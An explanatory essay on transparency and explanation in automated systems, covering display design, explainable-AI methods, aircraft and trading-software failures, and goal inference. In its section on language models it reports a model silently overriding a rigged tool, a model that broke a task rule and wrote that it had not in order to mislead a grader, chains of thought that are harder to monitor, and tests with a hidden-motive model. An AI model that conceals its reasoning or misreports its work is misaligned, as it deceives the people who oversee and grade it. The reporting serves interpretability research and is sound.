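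Seeing through a system saves attention and suits functions that are predictable and fail safely. Seeing into a system makes more sense when its choices depend on circumstances that the operator may know more about. The danger is that designers will leave a function that can fail harmfully in the background. MCAS stayed there even while it was pushing the nose of the 737 MAX down. Norman's imagined autopilot, which reports its growing corrections before it reaches its limit, combines the two approaches. Pilots can ignore it during normal flight and see its workings when they begin to matter.

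### Displays during the work or explanations afterwards

Designers also have to decide when operators should get this information. Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, like the National Academies, distinguishes live displays from explanations, which mainly concern past events and help people build a mental model, or general idea of how a system works.

Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues that displays available during the work are more useful when time is short. Someone supervising a car or an aircraft cannot study the reasons behind every action, and trying to could easily overload them. If the system continues to learn, an explanation that gave the operator an accurate mental model last month may also be out of date. A live display can show what the system can do now in the current situation.

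Endsley wants such displays to support awareness of the task, the AI and the teamwork between person and AI. In the bridge example, the operator would need to know whether the road is passable, whether the planner can handle the weather and who is responsible for checking that the robot arrives. Endsley still recommends explanations, but mainly for learning about the system and for decisions that allow enough time to consider them.

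Christopher Miller, a researcher cited by the National Academies, draws the opposite conclusion from the same shortage of time. He argues that operators in demanding military settings will be too busy to evaluate an AI system while it works, so they should get the information beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in reviews. His argument is convincing for facts that stay the same from one mission to the next, such as what each mode does. But a crew can't learn from a briefing that a sensor is about to fail on today's flight. Holder and colleagues treat information from outside the interface as an addition to the display, which seems the most sensible way to combine the two arguments.

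The right display also depends on how quickly the operator has to act. Barnes and colleagues recommend that planning displays focus on outcomes, while soldiers under fire need a few symbols they can read at a glance. In a driverless car, a display that suggests immediate action might make the driver intervene badly. They would rather the display warn of traffic and pedestrians ahead and the car handle emergency braking.

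*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) defines transparency as disclosing information and explainability as clarifying it, rather than separating the two by time. Under these definitions, a live display can do both, as it does at level 2 of the SAT model when it gives reasons for a plan. Verhagen applied the idea to a firefighting robot that proposes intermediate destinations and explains them while driving itself there.

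### Predictions about performance, trust and workload

Chen and colleagues predict that operators will perform better with a transparent display, more often accepting the system's correct suggestions and more often rejecting its wrong ones. A test of this prediction has to count both correct acceptances and correct rejections. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which people complied twice as often when they could see why a planner recommended re-routing a drone, but this is an improvement only if the planner was right.

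Chen and colleagues expect transparency to make trust better calibrated, so that it is high for a reliable system and low for an unreliable one, rather than to increase trust in general. The 2018 paper adds that showing uncertainty can increase trust in a less reliable system, because operators learn that the system will reveal its limits. Both effects are plausible, but together they allow almost any change in average trust to count as support for the theory. A better test is whether people rely on the system when it is right and stop relying on it when it is wrong.

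Transparency should increase workload, because operators have more to read and process. Level 3 may offset part of the increase by sparing operators some mental calculation. Barnes and colleagues point out that the early SAT experiments tested separate decisions, each a "frozen slice of time". Such experiments cannot show whether people can keep up with a transparent display as a situation changes.

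### What designers did not think to include

A display can show only what its designers provided for, and accidents often involve something they did not foresee. Machine learning makes this problem worse because, according to Endsley, even developers may not know which features of a situation a system is using or what biases it picked up in training. Endsley recommends that systems reveal their biases and limits to users, but someone must first discover them or build a system that can detect its own.

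Letting operators ask for more information helps only if they realise that something is missing, and people are bad at this. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between how aware people thought they were and how aware they actually were.

Designers can reduce omissions by starting early. Holder and colleagues recommend observing and interviewing users before designing anything, and describe a project that used the SAT model in this way for an AI system acting as a junior cybersecurity analyst. The project's designers listed the data, assessments and predictions that the system would need or produce, along with their uncertainties, and then worked out how the person working with it would use them. An entirely new kind of system may have no users to observe, in which case designers have to study the closest existing system. Holder and colleagues also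 want users' training to show them the system failing on real data from their own workplace, because product demonstrations often use data on which it does especially well.

A display that shows the information a system is acting on can also help operators find faults that the designers never imagined. The 737 MAX could have displayed a message that MCAS was lowering the nose because the angle of attack was too high. The message would have been wrong about the angle, but the Lion Air crew could have learned from it what was moving the stabilizer and which reading to doubt. Similarly, a nurse who could see the hospital robot's map might notice that it showed the ward in the wrong place.

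This works only if the operator knows something that the system does not and has time to compare it with what the system shows. If a planner has no data on flooding, its display will show a flooded road as clear, and an operator who has not heard about the flood will probably approve the route.

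## The view that the system must explain its decisions

The planner in the bridge example could show that it was avoiding a road because of a reported threat, since its designers had written that constraint into it. Many newer systems have no such reasons to show. Training a machine-learning model adjusts its internal numbers, sometimes billions of them, until its outputs fit a large set of examples, and even its developers cannot tell from those numbers why it made a particular decision. Engineers call such a model a black box. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) look for ways to explain these models' decisions.

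A medical case shows what supporters of this view hope to gain. Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015 how researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. But sending asthmatic patients home because of it could have killed them. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients, since it might have learned the same pattern and they had no way to check.

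Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. A doctor who sees the rule recognises it as a bad reason and can overrule the model, expect the same mistake with the next asthmatic patient, and ask the developers to remove the rule. Without the reason, the doctor has only a low-risk rating from a model that is usually right.

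*Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to operators. Some automation warns of danger, and some physically prevents actions it classes as dangerous. An operator who does not know why the controls have stopped responding may react in ways nobody planned for. The explanation people need also depends on their role. A passenger wants a simple account, a pilot wants technical detail, a developer wants to find the fault, and a regulator wants evidence that the system meets a standard.

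### What people want from an explanation

AI researchers often relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Tim Miller thought this was a mistake, because the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help someone who doesn't understand it. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other.

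Miller's most important finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. A borrower who asks why the bank refused a loan may mean "why didn't you approve it?" or "why did you refuse me and not my neighbour, who earns the same?", and the two questions need different answers. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that this can make explaining easier because, as the philosopher Peter Lipton argued, one only has to find the difference between the two cases, not all the causes of either. But people often leave the comparison unsaid, so the system has to guess it or ask.

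People also expect an explanation to give only some of the causes. A bank's refusal of a loan depends on the borrower's debts, interest rates and the bank's reserves, but people pick one or two causes, and psychological biases affect which ones. They find probabilities less satisfying than causes. "Most applicants like you fall behind" is a poor explanation, even if true, unless it comes with an account of why they fall behind.

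Finally, explaining is social: it usually happens in a conversation, and the explainer takes into account what the other person seems to know already. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that identifies spiders and insects in pictures. A user asks why it labelled a picture as a spider and not a beetle, and it answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The user objects that an octopus also has eight legs. The program replies that it only classifies arthropods, the group that includes spiders and insects. This information would have been out of place in the first answer, but the user needed it after bringing up the octopus.

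These findings describe what people accept as an explanation. A short causal story that fits the listener's question tends to satisfy the listener even if it is false, so a designer who follows Miller's advice also needs a way to make sure the story is true.

### One refused loan, explained three ways

A made-up lender shows how the main methods work. Its program approves applicants who score at least 60. The score starts at 50, gains one point for every £1,000 of income and loses two for every £1,000 of debt. It loses another 12 points if debt exceeds a third of income. An applicant who does not know this formula earns £30,000 and owes £12,000. The applicant's score is 50 + 30 − 24 − 12 = 44, so the lender refuses the loan.

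**Feature attribution** divides the credit or blame for an output among the inputs, which researchers call features. It needs a reference case for comparison, here a typical applicant who earns £40,000, owes £6,000 and scores 78. The method has to share out the difference of 34 points between income and debt. Many programs do this with a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group among its members. The share of feature *i* is

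$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* features, and *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*. The value *v(S)* is the score when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. In plain terms, one starts with the typical applicant and switches the features one at a time to the real applicant's values. The share of a feature is the change in score when it switches, averaged over every possible order. Two features give four combinations:

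| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| £40,000 | £6,000 | 78 |
| £30,000 | £6,000 | 68 |
| £40,000 | £12,000 | 66 |
| £30,000 | £12,000 | 44 |

Switching income first lowers the score by 10 points, and switching it after debt lowers it by 22, so income's share is the average, −16. Switching debt first lowers the score by 12 points, and switching it after income lowers it by 24, so debt's share is −18. The formula guarantees that the shares add up to the full 34-point drop.

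The shares do not reveal the extra 12-point penalty that applies only when a low income and a high debt occur together, because the formula splits it equally between the two features. The applicant also cannot tell from −16 and −18 what would be enough for an approval. The shares also depend on the reference case. If the reference is somebody who earns £60,000 and also owes £12,000, the formula attributes the whole difference in score to income. Choosing the reference means choosing the answer to Miller's question "instead of what?", and a designer may make that choice without telling anyone. With 20 features there are more than a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample.

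**A counterfactual explanation** gives a change to the input, normally the smallest one, that would have produced a different decision. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed it in 2017 for people affected by automated decisions, and *Semantics and explanation* (2020) notes that it fits Miller's finding that people ask contrastive questions well. If the applicant owed £2,000 less, the debt would be exactly a third of the income, the extra penalty would disappear and the score would be 60. Raising income alone would take another £6,000, and no combination of the two changes would total less than £2,000. The explanation is therefore: "You would have been approved if you had owed £10,000 instead of £12,000."

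This is more useful to the applicant than the shares, but it leaves out the other route, an income of £36,000, which somebody about to get a large pay rise would rather hear about. The "smallest" change also depends on how one measures size, and counting pounds treats £1,000 of income and £1,000 of debt as equally hard to change. With complicated models, the smallest change may mean nothing to a person. A doctor learns nothing from being told that the model would have classified a scan as healthy if a few dozen pixels had been slightly darker. *Semantics and explanation* shows that the procedure that finds these changes also produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people see no difference but a model gives a different answer.

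**An example-based explanation** shows similar earlier cases and how they turned out. The lender might find three past borrowers with nearly the same income and debts, two of whom fell behind on their payments. A loan officer who looks at their files may notice that those two had seasonal jobs, while this applicant has a permanent one. Neither of the other methods could have revealed this difference, because the program did not use information about job type. But the cases do not show which similarities matter. They also played no part in this decision, which came from the formula. Some models do decide by comparing a new case with stored ones, and in those models the similar cases are the real reason for the decision.

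The US military's research agency, DARPA, funded much research on methods like these. According to Kong and colleagues, it drew up its explainable AI programme in 2015 to help people understand, trust and manage AI systems. The research ran from 2017 to 2021. In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning, who set up the programme, and several colleagues concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everybody. They wrote that users preferred systems that gave explanations, but that the mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make people perform worse.

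### Readable models and evidence without a recommendation

Each of the three explanations of the loan decision described only part of a formula that fits in two sentences. The lender could have published the formula instead, which is roughly what the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019).

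Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black-box model cannot match the model in every case. If it did, a lender could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90 percent of applicants is wrong about the other 10 percent, and applicants cannot tell which group they are in.

For data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income or number of previous offences, Rudin disputes the usual reply that simple models are less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will offend again. It can draw on more than a hundred facts about a person, and its maker keeps the formula secret. Rudin and her colleagues found a list of three short rules, using only age, sex and number of previous offences, that predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS on data from a Florida county.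 She suggests that such cases are common, because when many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. For some high-stakes decisions she would forbid black boxes wherever a readable model performs as well.

Rudin's case for readable models is strong for loans and bail, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to sell a black box. Someone still has to read the model, as the researchers did with the asthma rule. Her argument is less helpful for images and language, where the inputs are pixels or words and no short list of rules works well. Her group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of stored examples, so the similar cases actually produce the decision. But nobody has built a model that is simple enough to read and can also write software or carry out a long task on the web.

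Miller later came to doubt the usual approach for a different reason. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he objects that systems make a recommendation and show only evidence that supports it, leaving the person just to accept or reject it. People who decide well tend to consider several possibilities and look for evidence for and against each. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which helps people do this without recommending a decision.

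A loan officer using such a system might be choosing between a full loan, a smaller loan and a refusal. The system could list the applicant's income as a reason for the full loan and the high ratio of debt to income as a reason against it. It could add that the debts exceed the lender's limit by only £2,000, which is a reason not to refuse outright. The officer can then add the applicant's permanent job to these reasons, or ask about another option, without having to overturn a decision by the system.

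Evaluative AI takes more of the officer's time, so it suits a few difficult decisions better than thousands of routine ones, and it cannot work where the system has to act within seconds. An officer who has already decided may look only at the evidence for their favourite option, and somebody still has to choose which evidence the system shows. The system could use feature attribution or similar cases to find that evidence, so evaluative AI changes how people use these methods more than it replaces them.

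### When the system writes its own explanation

For most of this history, researchers had to build one piece of software to explain another. A language model can answer "why?" itself, in whatever detail the user wants, and then answer follow-up questions. If the lender replaced its formula with a language model that read the whole application, the applicant could ask why it had refused her a loan but given one to a neighbour. That exchange would be very close to the conversation Miller described in 2017.

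A model trained to produce convincing text can give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its decision. An explanation is *plausible* if it makes sense to its reader and *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the output. Suppose a language model refuses someone a loan because of their postcode but writes that their debts are too high. The debts are high, so the explanation is plausible and true, but it is not faithful. If the applicant pays off the debts and applies again, the model will still refuse.

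People also give false explanations for their choices. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right. The shoppers said they chose it for its quality, and none of them mentioned its position. The case for explanation still depends on faithfulness, even if one could argue that it is unfair to demand more of machines than of people. A doctor can catch the asthma rule only if the explanation mentions asthma, and an operator who learns a false reason will predict the next decision wrongly.

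Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this text can affect the answer, but it may not include everything that did. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that more of a model's reasoning may go unwritten as models become more capable. Jack Lindsey works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites a report by OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

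An example from an earlier model shows how an operator can be misled without any false statement. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a software tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. A user would have assumed that the answer came from the tool, and would have had no reason to check whether the tool was broken.

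### Turning internal activity into text

A model's own account of its decisions may be incomplete, so one can try to examine its internal computations instead. For each word or piece of a word it processes, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. These contain information about what the model is doing, but people cannot read them directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into sentences.

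The method uses two further copies of the language model. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other uses only that description to rebuild the activation's numbers. The researchers train both copies together to make the rebuilt numbers as close to the originals as possible. They assume that a description that allows accurate rebuilding must contain much of the same information as the activation. After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals.

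With the rigged tool, the descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before the tool replied and then relied on its own answer. A separate method, which traces how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a script without macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. Its written output gave no reason for the line, but the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading whoever graded the task.

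Descriptions of this kind can also help developers fix a fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned that language long before the model began writing in it, which made the researchers suspect a particular error in the training data. They found that somebody had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

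The researchers also edited one description to test whether the descriptions are connected to what the model writes. The model was composing a couplet, and the description of its activations at the end of the first line included a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, turned it back into numbers and used these to adjust the model's activations. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" in only about half of the attempts, but this is still better evidence of faithfulness than a description that merely sounds right.

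The descriptions contain many false statements. Some are easy to catch, such as quotations that do not appear in the text the model was reading, but nobody can check statements about the model's reasoning so directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore advises people to look for recurring themes rather than trust single claims, and to confirm findings by other methods. The tool can still be useful. In a test with a model that researchers had given a hidden motive, an AI investigator found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the tool and in less than 3 percent without it.

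An independent experiment showed that accurate rebuilding does not guarantee a true description, which casts more doubt on the assumption behind the method. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested the effect of starting the training from false descriptions. The two copies normally practise first on another model's summaries of short passages, but here that model was told to write nonsense. The resulting tool rebuilt activations almost as well as one trained normally, accounting for 68 percent of the variation instead of 70, yet more than 99 percent of its claims about the passages were false. The copy that rebuilds the activations may need only a few correct details, such as the last word of the passage. The experiment used a small, older model, and Anthropic's own tool is more accurate. For Opus 4.6, 64 percent of its claims about a text's theme and 24 percent of its claims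 about details were true.

The tool also takes a lot of computation because it writes about 500 tokens (words or word pieces) for every activation. Using it on every part of a text becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. An AI agent's record of a long task can easily exceed that, and investigators then have to choose which parts to examine. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler tool that picks out individual concepts from a model's intermediate calculations but does not produce whole sentences.

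Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into components that people can interpret. Over the past year, it has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A team at Google DeepMind had already made a similar change, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). According to Lindsey, tools that inspect activations can catch problems that people would miss by reading a model's outputs, and Anthropic already uses them for monitoring, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They can give an investigator reason to doubt an agent's account of its work, but the investigator then has to find out by other means what the agent did.

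## The view that machines take their models and orders too literally

A system can report its progress, show its plan and give its true reasons, and still do the wrong thing because its model of the world is out of date or its instructions specify something nobody wants. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954) that a decision-making machine without the power to learn "will be completely literal-minded".

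Wiener illustrated this view with "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a father uses a talisman to wish for a sum of money. The money comes from his son's employer, as consolation for the son's death at the factory. Wiener thought that people who let a machine decide for them, without first examining the rules it followed, would end up like the father. He found a machine that could learn no more reassuring, and compared it to the djinnee in the bottle because nothing obliged it to make the decisions its owners would have made.

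In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener extended the warning to learning machines. By then, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, a draughts program could beat its programmer. Wiener expected somebody to eventually use a learning machine to direct a push-button war. Its makers could not train it on real wars, so they would have to use war games. If the scoring of the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

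An off switch does not solve the problem if the machine works faster than people can follow. Wiener compared the owner of such a machine to a patient with ataxia, who has healthy muscles but falls over because he cannot sense the position of his body. The owner can stop the machine but may not find out in time that it needs stopping. Wiener concluded that people who use machines they cannot interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put in is "the purpose which we really desire".

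### A wrong picture of the world and a missed purpose

Wiener's examples are mostly about purposes. The bottle factory would have ruined its owner even if its computer had kept a perfect count of the bottles in the warehouse. David Woods and Erik Hollnagel in 2006, and Sidney Dekker and Woods in 2024, use his phrase for a different fault. In their account, literal-minded automation acts in a way that is right for the world in its model but wrong for the actual one, and it cannot detect the difference. Wiener came closest to this idea when he described draughts programs that played the endgame clumsily because they still judged positions by the values that had worked when the board was full.

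The bottle factory's fault is that it follows instructions too literally. The two faults differ in what would repair them. A new map would get the hospital robot to the ward that had moved, but it would not help the robot that stood still all night because of a sleeping patient. That robot lacks information about the purpose of its order, which was presumably to avoid running into people.

Either fault is worse in a system that can act without approval and gives little sign of what it is doing. A spelling checker with a faulty dictionary underlines a correct word in a letter, and the writer ignores it. If the checker can replace words by itself, the mistake gets into the letter, and if it does not mark its changes, the writer may post the letter without noticing. A program that misunderstands "shorten this contract" does no harm by suggesting the removal of a vital clause, but it may do great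 harm if it deletes the clause without telling the user.

In 2000, Woods and Nadine Sarter described cockpit automation as strong, silent and difficult to direct, and MCAS had all three properties. Strong automation has the authority to act. Silent automation has low observability, meaning that an operator can't easily tell what it is doing and will do next. Automation that is difficult to direct leaves the operator without a good way to correct it.

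### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Dekker and Woods also cite the case of Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its software cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight used a program called a router to send its customers' orders to the exchanges. The router split each order into smaller ones and sent these out until it had bought or sold the full amount. Power Peg, an old function in the router, relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the small orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg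 still worked.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. It wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg. Without a working counter, Power Peg kept sending small orders after the market had filled the customers' orders. Another part of Knight's system had registered that these orders were complete but did not pass the information to the router.

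In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades involving 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for each minute of trading. The loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

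The router's behaviour would have been correct for an unfilled order. It could do so much damage because it was allowed to trade without any automatic limit on the total. There were signs of the problem, but they were hard to use. At about 8:01, an internal system began sending a group of staff emails with the words "Power Peg disabled", and it had sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

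After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a nominal limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from. Knight's technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The new code was not at fault, and removing it started Power Peg on those servers as well.

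### Checks, design limits and layers

One way to catch a wrong model is to compare it with another source of information. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the revised version of MCAS does this. It acts only if the two angle-of-attack sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees, and only once for each period of high readings. Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is wrong. A third sensor allows a majority vote, but the result can be wrong if two sensors fail in the same way. Data can also go wrong after leaving a good sensor. On Qantas flight 72, the aircraft's electronics mislabelled some readings, and the resulting errors were so brief that they got past the checks.

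A system can also check a reading against what should follow from it. Van Paassen and colleagues imagine a person watching the signals that went into MCAS on the two accident flights. The angle-of-attack reading was high from the start, yet the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. Anyone who understood stalls and knew that MCAS was there to correct them would have concluded that the sensor had failed. A programmer could write this check into the software, but only after thinking of that particular contradiction.

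Designers can also specify the conditions a system is meant for and make it stop, or hand over control, outside them. This works best where they can list those conditions almost completely. A lift, for example, moves in an otherwise empty shaft and opens its doors at a fixed number of floors. The computers that control aircraft engines also work in a narrow, well-understood setting, and are so reliable that van Paassen and colleagues see no meaningful way for pilots to improve safety by taking over. Street traffic is much harder because cars keep encountering things that nobody listed. Software can flag situations that differ statistically from those a system was developed on, but many unusual situations are harmless and some dangerous ones look ordinary, like the 212 normal customer orders that led to Knight's trading losses.

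Layered control puts independent limits on a system, so that its safety does not depend on its model being right. At Knight, one layer could have compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router had already bought 1,000, this check would have blocked the next order. A limit on the firm's total exposure could have stopped the trading even if that check had failed. With clear written guidance, the technicians could have known when to disconnect the router from the market. The SEC found that Knight had none of these protections, although it had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

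Such limits would have worked even though nobody foresaw that an old function would start on an eighth server, because they respond to the result rather than the cause. But a limit tight enough to catch errors early may also stop legitimate trading on an unusual day. Stopping is not always safe, either. A router can stop transmitting until someone repairs it, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its designers must provide a simpler controller or a ready pilot to take over.

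### Whether ordinary engineering is enough

Woods argues that no system can be made robust to everything. Designers build its model from the situations they foresee, but others keep arising. Adding safeguards helps with known cases but also makes the system more complicated, so its parts can interact in ways nobody expected. In a small recent example, a panel came off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight, and the loss of pressure triggered a device that automatically opens the cockpit door. According to van Paassen and colleagues, the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it.

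Dekker and Woods conclude that systems with a lot of authority will sometimes act on a wrong model, however well designed they are. They want every developer of such a system to treat this as one of the main hazards in testing and risk analysis. They also want developers to plan how supervisors will notice the problem and redirect the system before they have to take over completely, since full manual control may be difficult or impossible by then.

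Engineers can reply that each of these accidents had an ordinary fix. MCAS needed a second sensor. In the SEC's view, Knight could have averted the event with a written rule that someone must double-check the installation, and a test in 2005 could have revealed that Power Peg no longer worked. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces military software accidents back to how the software is developed. Armed forces often leave development to contractors and give the people who will use the software little say. If that is the cause, the answer is better purchasing and development, and a theory that machines are too literal adds little.

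Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* uses Dekker's earlier work to object to this way of reasoning. Once investigators know how an accident happened, they can easily name a step that would have prevented it, but naming that step does not explain why the people involved acted as they did with the information they had. The objection is a good reason not to blame one technician but a much weaker reason to reject the fix, because a second check on new software is worthwhile whether or not anyone could have foreseen this accident.

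Knight's history is better evidence against relying on such fixes alone. In October 2011 it ran a disaster-recovery test over a weekend, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using the test data to generate real price quotes. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised it for making only changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring". The second loss came ten months after the first and had a different cause.

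A cap on total exposure is ordinary engineering too, and it would have given Knight some protection against causes that nobody had thought of. So the engineers seem right that the remedies already exist, and Woods seems right that some of them must work even when nobody has predicted the fault. His more general claim is hard to test. A mismatch will almost certainly occur somewhere eventually, but a designer cannot learn from this how likely it is in a particular system or how much to spend on it. Some researchers who run simulator experiments have complained that stories about strong, silent machines are vivid but give them little to measure.

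### Orders that state their purpose

Checking a system's model does not help if the model is correct and the order is the problem. Armies have the same problem with people, since a subordinate who follows an order literally may defeat its purpose when the situation changes. The US Army deals with this partly through commander's intent, a short written statement of an operation's purpose, key tasks and conditions for success. Orders include the intent of commanders two levels up, so that a subordinate whose plan has failed can choose another that still serves the wider aim. The army calls this "disciplined initiative". Holder (2017), in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, studied how commander's intent could apply to robots.

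Suppose an officer orders a robot to watch the north road, and a flood then closes it. A robot that has only the order will keep watching an empty road. If the officer adds that the purpose is to warn the camp of approaching vehicles, the robot has a reason to watch the east track instead. The stated purpose also limits the robot's freedom, because chasing a vehicle would not help to warn the camp.

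People often misjudge what their commanders want. Holder recounts an experiment by Lawrence Shattuck in which battalion commanders wrote orders that included a statement of intent, and their company commanders used these to write their own orders. The company commanders then received two reports. In one, events had blocked the company's mission but the larger objective was still possible. In the other, the company had finished easily and early, and its commander had to decide what to do next.

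The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 responses matched their intent. On closer examination, six of those were poor matches, which leaves 11 good ones, about a third of the total. How long two officers had worked together made no significant difference, and some officers disagreed about the meaning of basic terms such as "delay". These figures measure agreement between officers, not military success, because a response that the commander had not intended might still have succeeded. They still suggest that a written purpose is far from a complete solution, even for people with the same training.

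In another experiment that Holder describes, some statements of intent set out priorities, such as how much weight to give to risk and cost, while others listed preferred courses of action. The priorities produced better agreement about what the commander wanted and made people more adaptable. A robot could follow priorities like these, and its operator could inspect them. But Holder concludes that neither people nor robots can rely on a statement of intent without background knowledge. The robot on the north road would have to know that vehicles can use the east track and that nobody else is watching it.

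### Inferring the goal behind the words

People who give a computer an instruction rarely add a statement of purpose, so the system has to infer their goal. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives one way to do this:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{words, context})\;\propto\;P(\text{words}\mid\text{goal})\times P(\text{goal}\mid\text{context})$$

The left side is the probability that the person has a certain goal, given what they said and the situation. The likelihood, *P*(words | goal), is the probability that somebody with that goal would choose those words. The prior, *P*(goal | context), is the probability of that goal in that situation before the person spoke. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying the likelihood by the prior for every possible goal, then dividing each product by their total, makes the probabilities add up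 to 1. This version of the rule assumes that the situation affects what people want but not how they phrase it.

Suppose a user types "clear the temporary folder" and might want to delete either every file in it or only the unused ones. Suppose also that the likelihood of those words is 0.9 if the user wants to delete every file and 0.6 if the user wants to delete only the unused ones. These likelihoods do not have to add up to 1, because each is the chance of the same words given a different goal. The table shows the result with two sets of priors.

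| | Every file | Only unused files |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the words | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| **Equal priors** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood × prior | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the goal | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| **Priors from the context** | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Likelihood × prior | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the goal | 0.27 | 0.73 |

With equal priors, only the words affect the result, and "every file" is the more likely meaning, with a probability of 0.60. This is roughly how literal instruction following works. If a program is running and has files open in the folder, the context changes the priors. Few people would want to delete files that are in use, so the priors become 0.2 for "every file" and 0.8 for "only unused files", and "only unused files" is now more likely, with a probability of about 0.73. For these words, "every file" is the better guess only when its prior is above 0.4.

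Acting on the less probable goal is sometimes safer. With equal priors, there is a 40 percent chance that deleting everything would destroy files the user wanted to keep. If that mistake were 100 times as bad as leaving unwanted files in the folder, the expected harm of deleting every file would be 0.4 × 100 = 40, compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for deleting only the unused ones. The system should therefore keep the files in use, even though the user probably wanted them gone.

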